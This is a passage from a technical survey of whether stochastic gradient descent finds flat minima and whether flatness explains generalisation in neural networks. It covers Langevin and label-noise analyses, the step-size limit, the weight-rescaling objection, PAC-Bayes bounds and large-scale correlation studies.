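A small difference in loss can cancel this advantage. At $\beta = 5{,}000$, the sharp basin becomes as likely as the flat one if its loss is lower by 0.007, and at $\beta = 50{,}000$ a difference of 0.0007 is enough. The weaker the noise, the more the process favours deep basins over wide ones. The number of basins also matters. If there were $2^{50}$ sharp basins for every flat one, the process would spend half its time in sharp ones.

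### Flat directions and slow mixing

If one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, so is the determinant, and the formula gives the basin an infinite weight. This is the usual case for neural networks: *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that critical points of their loss are typically highly degenerate. In reality, the prior or the higher-order terms of the loss limit the basin's width. With a Gaussian prior of width $\sigma_P$, the factor $1/\sqrt{\det H_k}$ becomes roughly

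$$\prod_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta\sigma_P^2 h_i}},$$

where $h_i$ are the eigenvalues. A flat direction now contributes a factor of 1. The logarithm of this product contains the same curvature term as the PAC-Bayes bound with a separate noise width for each weight, with $\beta$ in place of $n$.

The correction can remove most of the preference for flatness. With $\beta = 5{,}000$ and $\sigma_P^2 = 1/1{,}000$, doubling the curvature from 0.01 to 0.02 in 100 directions reduces a basin's weight by a factor of only 10. Doubling reduces the weight by a factor of $2^{50}$ only if the curvature in those directions is already well above 0.2.

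Flat directions also connect minima into valleys, and noise can move the weights along a valley without their crossing a ridge. Let $u$ be the position along the valley floor and $x$ the distance from it, and let the loss be $\frac12 h(u)x^2$. Langevin noise gives $x$ a variance of $1/(\beta h)$. The slope of the loss along the valley is $\frac12 h'(u)x^2$, which averages $h'(u)/(2\beta h)$. The weights therefore drift towards smaller $h$, where the valley is wider, as if the loss had an extra term $\frac{1}{2\beta}\ln h(u)$.

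This drift can be fast enough to matter. If the curvature in each of 100 directions falls by a factor of $e$ per unit of distance, then with $\beta = 5{,}000$ and a step size of 0.01 the weights move a distance of 1 in about 10,000 steps. Moving between separate valleys can take much longer, because the expected wait to cross a ridge grows exponentially with its height. The Laplace argument assumes that training runs long enough to move among the valleys. A practical run may reach a flatter part of the valley it starts in, but it is too short to explore the others.

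### Bayesian evidence and batch size

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the Laplace argument to explain why small batches often give a lower test error than large ones. They started from the *Bayesian evidence*, another name for the marginal likelihood of the training labels. Near a minimum, its negative logarithm is approximately

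$$C(w_k) + \frac12\sum_i \ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda},$$

where $C$ is the total training loss including weight decay, $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of its Hessian, and $\lambda$ is the weight-decay coefficient. The first term rewards deep minima and the second rewards broad ones. At the right temperature, Langevin dynamics visits each basin in proportion to its evidence.

They first tested the evidence on logistic regression, with 785 parameters and 800 images of the digits 0 and 1. With little weight decay, the model fitted random labels perfectly, but its evidence was always worse than that of tossing a coin for each label. For the true labels, the evidence was better than that of coin tossing over a range of weight decay values and peaked at the value that gave the lowest test loss.

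Smith and Le measured the noise in SGD by $\eta n/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. If some noise level best balances depth against breadth, the best batch size should grow in proportion to both the step size $\eta$ and the number of training examples $n$. They trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images and found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size was proportional to the step size over two orders of magnitude. In larger experiments, it was also proportional to the number of training examples once that number exceeded about 20,000.

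These results are good evidence that the level of noise affects the test error. They are much weaker evidence that flatness is the reason, because Smith and Le did not compute the Hessian or the Bayesian evidence for their networks. Weight decay also considerably shrank the gap between small-batch and full-batch training. Full-batch training with weight decay had slightly lower test accuracy than small-batch training without it, but also lower test loss.

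### The noise in SGD

Smith and Le acknowledge that SGD would match Langevin dynamics only if its noise were equally strong in every direction and did not change with the weights. Let $C$ now be the covariance of the gradients of single examples. A batch of size $B$ adds noise with covariance $\eta^2C/B$ at each step. Where the variance of the gradients is $c$, this noise is equivalent to Langevin noise with inverse temperature $2B/(\eta c)$.

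With a step size of 0.01, batches of 100, a million weights, and an average squared distance of 100 between a single gradient and the mean, the inverse temperature would be 200 million if the noise were spread evenly. If all the noise fell in 100 directions, it would be 20,000 in those directions and infinite in the rest. Some concentration is unavoidable because the covariance of $n$ gradients has rank below $n$. With 50,000 examples and a million weights, at least 95% of the directions receive no noise at a given point.

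Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out how SGD moves near a minimum under four assumptions:

1. The batch noise is Gaussian.
2. Its covariance is constant in the region that SGD visits.
3. The steps are small enough to treat time as continuous.
4. The loss is quadratic, with positive curvature in every direction.

SGD is then an *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, in which a linear pull towards the minimum balances constant noise. It settles into a Gaussian centred on the minimum, whose covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

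$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C.$$

If $H$ and $C$ share axes, the variance along axis $i$ is $\eta c_i/(2Bh_i)$. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, the weights spread out most in flat directions, as in Langevin dynamics. When the noise is proportional to the curvature, they spread equally in all the directions that have noise. Mandt and colleagues found that the predicted covariance closely matched SGD runs on linear regression.

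For large networks, the first half of the fourth assumption may hold locally, but the second half fails. Mandt and colleagues also note that low-rank noise gives a low-rank $\Sigma$, and they assume full rank to avoid this. More importantly, the model describes only how SGD moves around one minimum, so it cannot explain why SGD ended up there instead of at a sharper one.

### A bound for batch size and step size

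He, Liu and Tao (2019), in *Control Batch Size and Learning Rate to Generalize Well*, put this Gaussian into McAllester's bound as the posterior. When $H$ and $C$ share the same axes, the KL term in their bound is

$$\frac12\sum_i\left(\sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_i^2\right), \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{\eta c_i}{2Bh_i}.$$

As long as the variances are below 1, smaller batches, larger steps and lower curvature widen the posterior and reduce this term. He et al. conclude that the ratio of batch size to step size should not be too large.

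The formula is the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior of width 1 with the same centre as the posterior, so it omits the distance that training moved the weights. If the centre is a minimum of the training loss, the prior depends on the training data, which violates the theorem's assumptions. He and colleagues instead define their quadratic loss on fresh data, but then the distribution of the final weights does not depend on the training set, and there is no overfitting to explain. Even if we accept the formula, the bound is vacuous for large networks and infinite for low-rank noise. With a million weights and a posterior width of 0.01, the KL term is 4.1 million, which for 50,000 examples allows a generalization gap of 6.4.

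He and colleagues also trained 1,600 networks on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, covering every combination of 20 batch sizes from 16 to 320 and 20 step sizes from 0.01 to 0.20. Test accuracy fell as the batch size grew. For a ResNet-110, the rank correlation between the two had a magnitude of at least 0.9 at every step size. For a VGG-19 on CIFAR100, the magnitude fell from 0.99 at the smallest step size to 0.57 at the largest.

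The pattern is clear, but differences in effective training length could also explain it. Every network trained for 200 passes through the data, so its step sizes add up to $200\,n\eta/B$. A network with a higher ratio of step size to batch size therefore had more noise and also, in effect, trained for longer. When Smith and Le varied the step size, they avoided this problem by running $10{,}000/\eta$ steps each time. He and colleagues did not measure flatness either.

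### Noisy labels

The best proof that noise can lead training to flat minima is for *label-noise SGD*, a modified version of SGD that adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step before computing the gradient. Ordinary batch noise vanishes when the model fits the data perfectly, because the gradient of every example is then zero, but label noise remains.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, analysed this algorithm for squared loss. The valley example shows why it finds flatter regions. Near a perfect fit, label noise with standard deviation $\sigma_y$ disturbs the weights in each direction in proportion to the curvature there. The stronger pull back to the valley floor cancels this, so for small steps $x$ has the same variance, $\eta\sigma_y^2/2B$, whatever the curvature. The average slope along the valley is then $\eta\sigma_y^2h'(u)/4B$.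 Over all directions, this acts like an extra term in the loss,

$$\frac{\eta\sigma_y^2}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H.$$

Langevin noise penalises the logarithm of the determinant, whereas label noise penalises the trace, the measure of flatness in the simplest PAC-Bayes bound.

Guy Blanc and colleagues had earlier proved that label noise moves the weights in this direction, but their proof covered only a distance too small to affect the network's predictions. Damian and colleagues proved that this movement continues until the weights come close to a stationary point of the penalised loss, in a number of steps polynomial in the required accuracy. Their theorem requires a smooth network and a starting point near a perfect fit, and it does not guarantee that the stationary point is flat.

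In experiments, they started a ResNet18 from two poor solutions on CIFAR10, both with 100% training accuracy. One came from full-batch training and had 76% test accuracy. The other came from training on random labels first and had 48% test accuracy. After further training with 20% of the labels flipped at random, the first network matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD, and the second came within 1 percentage point. The Hessian trace fell as the test accuracy rose. However, ordinary SGD from random weights had reached this accuracy without any label noise, so the experiment does not explain why ordinary SGD succeeds.

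*The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) found a larger benefit in deep matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a matrix as a product of several others. Label-noise SGD reduced the Hessian trace and reached the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which generalised well. Ordinary mini-batch SGD had a much larger final test loss.

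Noise in the labels can also lead to sharp minima. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, start from earlier results that SGD with small steps approximately minimises

$$J(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g_B(w)\rVert^2\right],$$

where $g_B$ is the gradient on a random batch. Among equally good minima, SGD therefore prefers the one where gradients fluctuate least. For a network with several outputs, the fluctuation weights each output's sensitivity by the amount of noise in its labels, while the Hessian trace weights all outputs equally.

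Xu and colleagues solved this problem exactly for deep linear networks, in which every layer multiplies its input by a matrix. SGD picks the flattest minimum only when the label noise is equally strong in all directions of the output. If the noise in one of two outputs has 100 times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, their formula implies that a very deep network ends up about 25 times as sharp as the flattest minimum. Switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening in their linear experiments. Uneven label noise also led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including transformers. Xu and colleagues point out that text has uneven noise, since common function words are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

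According to these results, whether noise leads training to flat minima depends on how gradient noise relates to curvature. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, tested a common assumption about this relation in small networks. They found that the noise covariance was nearly proportional to the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the Hessian when the model fits the data well, but the scale of the covariance did not match their theory.

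### The step-size limit

A large step size can keep gradient descent from settling in sharp minima, even without noise. On a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta h$ at each step. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weights farther from it. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is a curvature of 200. At a curvature of 210, the distance grows by 10% per step, or nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps.

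Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that in full-batch training the largest Hessian eigenvalue typically rises to about this limit, $2/\eta$, and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but continues to fall over longer periods. In such runs, training moves towards sharper regions until the step size prevents further sharpening.

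The valley example also explains the hovering. When the curvature passes $2/\eta$, the oscillation in $x$ grows, and the slope $\frac12h'(u)x^2$ pushes the weights towards lower curvature until the oscillation dies down. Here a deterministic oscillation plays the role that noise plays in Langevin dynamics. The two effects combine in the analysis of Damian and colleagues, where the penalty from label noise grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches $2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.01, the penalty for an eigenvalue of 190 is about three times what the trace formula gives.

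The limit of $2/\eta$ is the same for every batch size, so it can't explain why smaller batches did better at a fixed step size. But training on batches lowers the limit, and smaller batches lower it more. Suppose one example in a hundred supplies all the curvature $h$ in some direction. With independently drawn batches of size $B$, the average squared distance from the minimum shrinks only if $h(1+99/B)$ is below $2/\eta$. For a step size of 0.01, the limit on $h$ is then about 100 for batches of 100, and 18 for batches of 10. The lower limit applies even when the model fits the data perfectly, because batch noise then vanishes at the minimum but not near it.

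Both limits apply to the largest eigenvalue, while the PAC-Bayes bound depends on the trace or on the whole spectrum. A Hessian with a million eigenvalues just below 200 would satisfy the step-size limit but have a trace of nearly 200 million. The limit therefore rules out the sharpest minima but does not guarantee a useful bound.

### Training without gradient noise

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2021) tested whether batch noise is essential for good generalisation or whether full-batch training can match SGD with the right tuning. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 using the exact gradient over the whole training set. With the usual settings, it did much worse than SGD. Training longer and capping the size of the gradients closed most of the gap, and adding a penalty on gradient size closed the rest. The final test accuracy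 was above 95%, about the same as for well-tuned SGD.

Randomness is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this task. The effect of the noise may still be necessary, because Geiping and colleagues modelled their penalty on it. The penalty is closely related to the second term in the formula of Xu and colleagues, which SGD minimises implicitly. The experiment is a more serious problem for bounds that add up the noise over the steps, because they do not cover noiseless runs.

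Step size and noise can also interact, so a large step is not always a substitute for noise. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) cites theoretical work on sparse regression, where only a few inputs matter. For the simple networks studied there, large steps systematically improve SGD but harm full-batch gradient descent.

### From flat minima to low test error

If noise leads training to a minimum within a constant factor of the flattest, the two-layer networks of Vardhan and colleagues provably have low test error. Once the hidden units are rescaled to equal size, the flattest perfect fits are those in which no unit has an output weight far above the average. With such small output weights, the network can fit all the labels only if its hidden units respond to the right directions in the input.

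Their theorem is about the solutions, whichever method finds them. In their experiments, with 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, they fixed the hidden units and used convex optimisation to find the flattest output weights, so they didn't test whether SGD would find them. Damian and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that it would, because it guarantees only a stationary point, which may be far from the flattest solution, and its smoothness condition excludes ReLU networks.

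The noise can be designed to favour flat minima. In *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2026) change SGLD only by computing each gradient at a randomly perturbed copy of the weights. On average over Gaussian perturbations of width $\sigma$, this approximately adds the penalty $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$ to the training loss, the same term as in the simplest PAC-Bayes bound.

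The width $\sigma$ depends on the temperature, and the experiments use $\sigma = \beta^{-0.275}$. At $\beta = 5{,}000$ the width is about 0.096, and lowering the trace by 1 multiplies the stationary density by about $10^{10}$. Each step still needs only one gradient.

Bruno and colleagues describe the stationary distribution of ordinary SGLD as largely insensitive to the shape of the loss. This is true of the density at a point, but by the Laplace argument, the total probability of a basin does depend on its shape. Their method adds an explicit bias toward flatness at every point.

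They prove that the method's stationary distribution is close to the Gibbs distribution for the penalised loss, that the process converges to it, and that the average penalised loss approaches its minimum. These guarantees are very weak for large networks. The constants in the convergence bound grow exponentially with $\beta$ and the number of weights. With their setting of $\sigma$, halving one term in the bound on the distance between the two distributions would require increasing $\beta$ by a factor of about $10^{12}$. They also do not bound the gap between training and test error, so the theory shows that the method favours flat regions but not that solutions there generalise.

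In practice, the method found flatter solutions. For a ResNet-34 trained on a version of CIFAR10 with human labelling errors, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue were much smaller than with SGD or SGLD. Test accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 89.3% for SGD. Random perturbations also make it harder to fit wrong labels, so the higher accuracy may not be due to flatness alone.

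## Does flatness mean anything when weights can be rescaled?

Weight settings that compute the same function can differ enormously in sharpness. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) argued from this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most definitions of flatness cannot explain generalisation as they stand. The objection still partly applies to PAC-Bayes bounds, because the prior also depends on the scale of the weights.

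### The rescaling argument

Most modern image networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Doubling its input therefore doubles its output. If we multiply the weights in one layer by a positive number $c$ and divide the weights in the next layer by $c$, the function stays the same. But the Hessian entries for the first layer are divided by $c^2$, and those for the next layer are multiplied by $c^2$.

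The smallest example has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and a model that outputs their product. Fit it to the target 1 with the loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$. Every point on the curve $ab = 1$ is a perfect fit, and the Hessian there is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with trace $a^2+b^2$. At $(1, 1)$ the trace is 2. At $(10, 0.1)$ it is 100.01, for the same function. Gaussian noise of width 0.1 in both weights raises the average loss by 0.01 at the first point and by 0.50 at the second.

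Other definitions of flatness don't solve the problem. The highest loss within a distance of 0.1 is about 0.011 around $(1, 1)$ but 0.50 around $(10, 0.1)$, where a step of that length can set $b$ to zero. Another definition uses the volume of the connected region around a minimum with nearly the same loss, but Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless a layer's weights are all zero. In deeper networks, rescaling can also sharpen many directions at once, so counting the sharp directions doesn't help.

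However, rescaling can only flatten a minimum so far, although it can sharpen it without limit. On the curve $ab = 1$, the trace never falls below 2. More generally, if two layers contribute $T_1$ and $T_2$ to the trace, rescaling changes the total to $T_1/c^2 + c^2T_2$, which is at least $2\sqrt{T_1T_2}$. Rescaling therefore shows that sharp minima don't have to generalise badly, but it can't make every badly generalising network look flat. The lowest trace over all rescalings is still meaningful, and it is close to what Vardhan and colleagues study in their two-layer networks.

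Training may also avoid very lopsided solutions. In the two-weight model, gradient descent with tiny steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so a run that starts at $(0.1, 0.2)$ ends near $(0.99, 1.01)$. Label noise then pushes the weights towards $(1, 1)$, where the trace is lowest. But rescaling can still distort comparisons of flatness between networks with different architectures or starting scales.

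### The prior sets the scale

Dinh and colleagues trace the problem to the older arguments for flat minima, which rely on a KL divergence. Applying the same change of variables to both distributions does not affect the KL divergence between them, but it can change flatness.

In the two-weight model, let $P$ be a Gaussian of width 1 around the origin and $Q$ a Gaussian of width 0.1 around $(1, 1)$. The KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is 4.6. Multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 throughout $Q$ moves its centre to $(10, 0.1)$ and changes its widths to 1 and 0.01. The product $ab$ has the same distribution as before, so the stochastic network is the same, but its KL divergence from $P$ is now 54.1. Rescaling $P$ in the same way would bring the divergence back to 4.6, but $P$ is fixed before training.

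Rescaling also increases the value of the simple formula with one noise width for all weights. The trace $T$ and the squared distance from the origin $D^2$ both rise from 2 to 100.01. Their product $TD^2$ rises from 4 to about 10,000, so the cube-root formula for the gap grows nearly fourteenfold.

### The best bound over equivalent weights

Because the theorem holds for every $Q$ at once, we may use whichever rescaled copy of $Q$ has the lowest KL divergence. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) turned this into an algorithm in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* and showed how much further the divergence could be reduced in principle.

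Ideally, we would compare the functions instead of the weights. In the two-weight model, the product $ab$ determines the function, so the proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem works equally well with the distributions of $ab$ under $Q$ and $P$. Their KL divergence is about 2.5, whether $Q$ is centred on $(1, 1)$ or $(10, 0.1)$. This is lower than 4.6 because it excludes differences in position along the curve, which have no effect on the function.

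For a ReLU network, one can replace $ab$ with the products of the weights along every route from an input to an output, together with the sign of each weight. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the distributions of these quantities is never higher than the one between the distributions of the weights. But they know of no practical way to compute it. A product of Gaussian weights is not Gaussian, and the KL divergence between the distributions of two such products rarely has a formula. Routes also share weights, so the products depend on one another and the divergence does not split into a sum of simple terms. There are also far too many routes. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 600 units and 10 outputs has 2.8 billion.

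A second option is to rescale the hidden units by random factors that may depend on the weights. This can also lower the KL divergence, but finding the best factors means searching over all joint distributions of factors and weights.

They can compute the best fixed factor for each hidden unit. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the KL divergence is a strictly convex function of the logarithms of these factors, so it has a single minimum. The algorithm finds it by cycling through the units and solving for one factor at a time. In the two-weight model, this brings the KL divergence back down from 54.1 to 4.6.

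Rouchouse and colleagues tested the algorithm on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a convolutional CIFAR10 network with 5.2 million. It typically cut the KL divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half, which made some vacuous bounds informative. The proof that the algorithm finds the best factors doesn't cover priors centred on the random starting weights, which Dziugaite and Roy found worked much better than priors centred on zero.

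The volume bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis avoids the problem altogether, because it counts every rescaled copy of a solution automatically.

### Measures that survive rescaling

Other researchers have kept a single number for sharpness but changed its definition, usually by comparing curvature with something that scales along with it.

| Measure | How it removes the scale | Rescaling that leaves it unchanged |
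|---|---|---|
| Matrix-normalised sharpness | Multiplies by the size of each weight matrix | Whole layers |
| Normalised sharpness | Gives each row and column its own scale | Whole layers and single units |
| Relative flatness | Perturbs a layer in proportion to its weights | Whole layers |
| Adaptive sharpness | Perturbs each weight in proportion to its size | Whole layers and single units |
| Rényi sharpness | Uses only the relative sizes of a layer's eigenvalues | Whole layers |
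| Fisher-based sharpness | Divides by the model's sensitivity to its weights | Any smooth change of variables, if the matrix is exact and invertible |

The first two come from *Normalized Flat Minima*, which derives them from a PAC-Bayes bound. For the first, each weight matrix gets its own prior width, chosen after training from a list fixed in advance. With the best widths, the terms for noise and KL divergence add up to a multiple of

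$$\sum_l \lVert W_l\rVert\sqrt{T_l},$$

where $\lVert W_l\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights in layer $l$, and $T_l$ is that layer's part of the Hessian trace. Multiplying a layer by $c$ multiplies the first factor by $c$ and divides the second by $c$. In the two-weight model, the sum is 2 all along the curve.

This does not cover the rescaling of a single hidden unit, which multiplies one row of a matrix and divides one column of the next. In an example with two 2×2 matrices, rescaling one unit by 10 raises the norm of the second matrix from 13.2 to 86.6, while the norm of the first falls only from 5.5 to 5.0. Normalised sharpness handles this case by making each weight's noise width the product of a row factor and a column factor.

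The extra flexibility loosens an actual guarantee. The list of widths consists of all the positive floating-point numbers, and choosing one of about two billion 32-bit values adds 21.5 to the KL divergence. Choosing one width for each of three matrices adds only 64. But a network with 784 inputs, two layers of 600 units and 10 outputs has 3,194 row and column factors, and choosing them all adds about 69,000. With 55,000 examples, that alone allows a gap of 0.79. A coarser list would reduce this term, but rescaling $Q$ as Rouchouse and colleagues do adds nothing to the divergence.

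Relative flatness (Petzka et al., 2021) and adaptive sharpness (Kwon et al., 2021) both use perturbations proportional to the weights. If $a$ becomes $a(1+u)$ and $b$ becomes $b(1+v)$, the product $ab$ at a perfect fit changes from 1 to $(1+u)(1+v)$, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Adaptive sharpness uses the worst such perturbation of a given size. Turning per-weight scaling into a PAC-Bayes bound is harder, because the prior would need a separately chosen width for every weight. *Normalized Flat Minima* points out that such a bound is no better than counting parameters.

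Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, look at how unevenly curvature is spread over the directions within one layer. They divide the eigenvalues of the layer's Hessian by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and define sharpness as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number other than 1. The value is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so the shares don't change. But the shares also stay the same if the loss really does become 100 times steeper in every direction, so this number doesn't measure how much noise the layer tolerates.

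One of their generalisation bounds takes $Q$ to be uniform over an ellipsoid of low loss around the minimum, and $P$ to be uniform over a ball that contains it. The KL divergence is then the logarithm of the ball's volume divided by the ellipsoid's. If the ball is fixed in advance, the divergence includes the term $\frac12\ln\det H$, which changes when we rescale the layer. For a given trace, this term is highest when the eigenvalues are equal, which is the case Rényi sharpness treats as flattest. If we instead fit the ball tightly around the ellipsoid after training, the scale cancels and equal eigenvalues give the lowest divergence, but the prior then depends on the training data. Neither choice gives a valid bound that supports Rényi sharpness.

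### Fisher-based sharpness

Ahmed and colleagues make the broadest claim of invariance. They define sharpness as $\mathrm{tr}(G^{-1}H)$, where $G$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to each change in the weights. At a minimum, a smooth change of variables transforms $G$ and $H$ in the same way, so the trace stays the same.

The formula requires $G$ to have an inverse, which exact rescaling symmetry rules out. Moving along the curve $ab = 1$ changes no prediction, so $G$ is zero in that direction. Dinh and colleagues had already noted that this happens in ReLU networks. If we ignore such directions, the sharpness in the two-weight model with Gaussian errors is exactly 1 at every perfect fit, because $G$ equals $H$ there. The measure has a similar problem in larger networks that fit their data well, where $G$ approximates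 $H$ and it comes close to counting directions.

In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues estimated only the diagonal of $G$ and added a small constant to avoid dividing by nearly zero. This constant does not rescale with the weights, so the invariance is only approximate. For SGD on MNIST, the estimated sharpness was nearly proportional to the ordinary Hessian trace, at 485 to 500 times its value for all three batch sizes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute such proportionality to a Fisher matrix that is nearly the same in all directions. An added constant of about 0.002, much larger than the Fisher entries, would produce the same pattern.

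Their PAC-Bayes bound is not invariant under rescaling, even with the exact Fisher matrix. It uses Gaussians with equal noise in every direction, centred on the starting weights and the trained weights. The proof treats the distance between these centres as a constant, although rescaling changes it. The final formula also contains the smallest eigenvalue of $G$, which changes under rescaling. When the symmetry is exact, this eigenvalue is zero and the bound is infinite.

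The bound also has sharpness in the denominator, so it falls as sharpness rises, the opposite of what Ahmed and colleagues conclude. The proof relies on the inequality $x - 1 - \ln x \le x$, which is false for $x$ below about 0.37. This error removes most of the KL divergence that comes from making $Q$ narrower than $P$. For a million weights with noise a tenth as wide as the prior, that divergence is about 1.8 million, but the proof's inequality gives only 5,000. An invariant bound would need noise shaped by $G$ in both distributions, but $G$ depends on the trained weights, and the prior must not depend on them.

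### Networks with normalisation layers

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which bring the signals passing through them to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights that feed such a layer by $c$ has no effect on the function, even if the next layer stays the same. The curvature for those weights falls by a factor of $c^2$, so a large enough $c$ can make them look as flat as we like. Dinh and colleagues make the same point about weight normalisation, a related method. The problem also arises in ordinary training. *Normalized Flat Minima* found that in larger networks with normalisation layers, the plain Hessian trace no longer distinguished networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones.

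Zhang and Louis give a training schedule that scales up the weights at every step without changing any predictions. It applies to networks whose function stays the same when all the trained weights are multiplied by the same positive number. When the weights are $c$ times as large, the gradient is $1/c$ times as large, so multiplying the step size by $c^2$ makes the step $c$ times as long. The larger weights therefore stay proportional to the original ones.

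They prove an exact version for SGD with momentum and weight decay, extending earlier work by Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora. For a suitable $\alpha$ below 1, the step size grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$ at every step, and the weight decay shrinks to match. After $t$ steps, the weights are exactly $\alpha^{-t}$ times those of the ordinary run. With momentum 0.9, an initial step size of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0005, $\alpha = 0.9$ satisfies the theorem's conditions. After 100 steps, the weights are about 38,000 times as large and the Hessian trace is 1.4 billion times smaller, but the two networks make identical predictions.

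Zhang and Louis tested the schedule on MNIST with a fully connected network that had a normalisation layer after each hidden layer. As they increased the rate of inflation, test error barely changed, but several measures based on PAC-Bayes bounds rose by many orders of magnitude, with or without weight decay. The simplest of these depends on $\lVert w\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the noise width. If all the weights grew together, the noise they tolerate would grow too, and this ratio would stay the same. But the final layer was frozen at its original size, so its tolerance did not grow, which may be why a single $\sigma$ for the whole network could not grow in proportion to the weights.

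A PAC-Bayes bound can avoid this problem. The theorem allows any $Q$, so we can shrink the inflated weights back to their ordinary size before evaluating the bound, and both runs then get the same guarantee.

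## Does robustness to weight noise predict test error?

A PAC-Bayes bound is only an upper limit, so a network with a worse bound may still have a lower test error. Researchers have trained hundreds or thousands of networks to test whether those that tolerate more weight noise generalise better. In small convolutional networks they often do, but in other networks the relationship disappears or reverses. Part of the relationship seems to come from training settings that affect both noise tolerance and test error.

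### Large batches and sharp minima

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) revived interest in the question. Practitioners usually train on batches of 32 to 512 examples, and test accuracy tends to drop when they use much larger ones. Keskar and colleagues found that large-batch training tended to end in sharp minima and small-batch training in flat ones. They attributed the difference to the noise in small-batch gradients.

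But for a given number of passes through the data, larger batches also mean fewer steps. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the lost accuracy to this and found that more steps could recover it. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later work on ImageNet used batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, by starting with small steps and then raising the step size in proportion to the batch size. Because batch size changes several things at once, comparing two batch sizes can't show which change affects the test error. Small-batch runs also ended farther from their starting weights, which increases the penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound with a prior centred there.

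### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR10, using every combination of three values each for batch size, step size, weight decay, depth, width, optimiser and dropout (randomly switching off hidden units during training). Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN, brought the total to over 10,000. They trained the networks to about the same training loss, so that this loss would not predict their ranking, and then computed more than 40 measures for each network.

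Their score uses Kendall's rank correlation, which compares networks in pairs. A pair is in the right order if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap. The correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect measure scores 1. Jiang and colleagues calculated it among networks that differed in only one setting, and then averaged over the settings. This helps keep a measure from scoring well just because it tracks a single influential setting. A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise at random would have an ordinary correlation of 0.362, but a score of only 0.11.

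| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Product of the layers' largest singular values | −0.434 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.341 |
| Number of weights | −0.154 |
| Path norm | 0.311 |
| Norm of the weights divided by tolerated average-case noise | 0.360 |
| Norm of the weights divided by tolerated worst-case noise | 0.398 |
| The true gap plus a random error of about 2 percentage points | 0.487 |
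| Sharpness under worst-case noise scaled to each weight | 0.516 |

For the noise measures, Jiang and colleagues searched for the largest perturbation that kept the training error at or below 10%. A score of 0.360 means the measure ordered about 68% of pairs correctly, and 0.398 means about 70%. Leaving out the norm made little difference. Scaling the noise to the size of each weight helped more, and the resulting measure ranked networks better than estimates of the true gaps accurate to within about 2 points. They concluded that sharpness measures performed best overall.

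Some results don't fit PAC-Bayes theory well. Robustness to worst-case weight noise predicted the gap between training and test error better than robustness to average noise did, although average noise gives the tighter bound. Networks whose weights ended farther from their starting values tended to have smaller gaps, even though a larger distance makes the bound looser.

### Training settings as a common cause

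A training setting can change both sharpness and the gap even if neither affects the other. Jiang and colleagues showed how much this could matter by scoring simple baseline rules that ignore the trained network, such as "a larger step size gives a smaller gap".

| Setting that varies | Score of the simple rule | Score of the best sharpness measure |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.652 | 0.570 |
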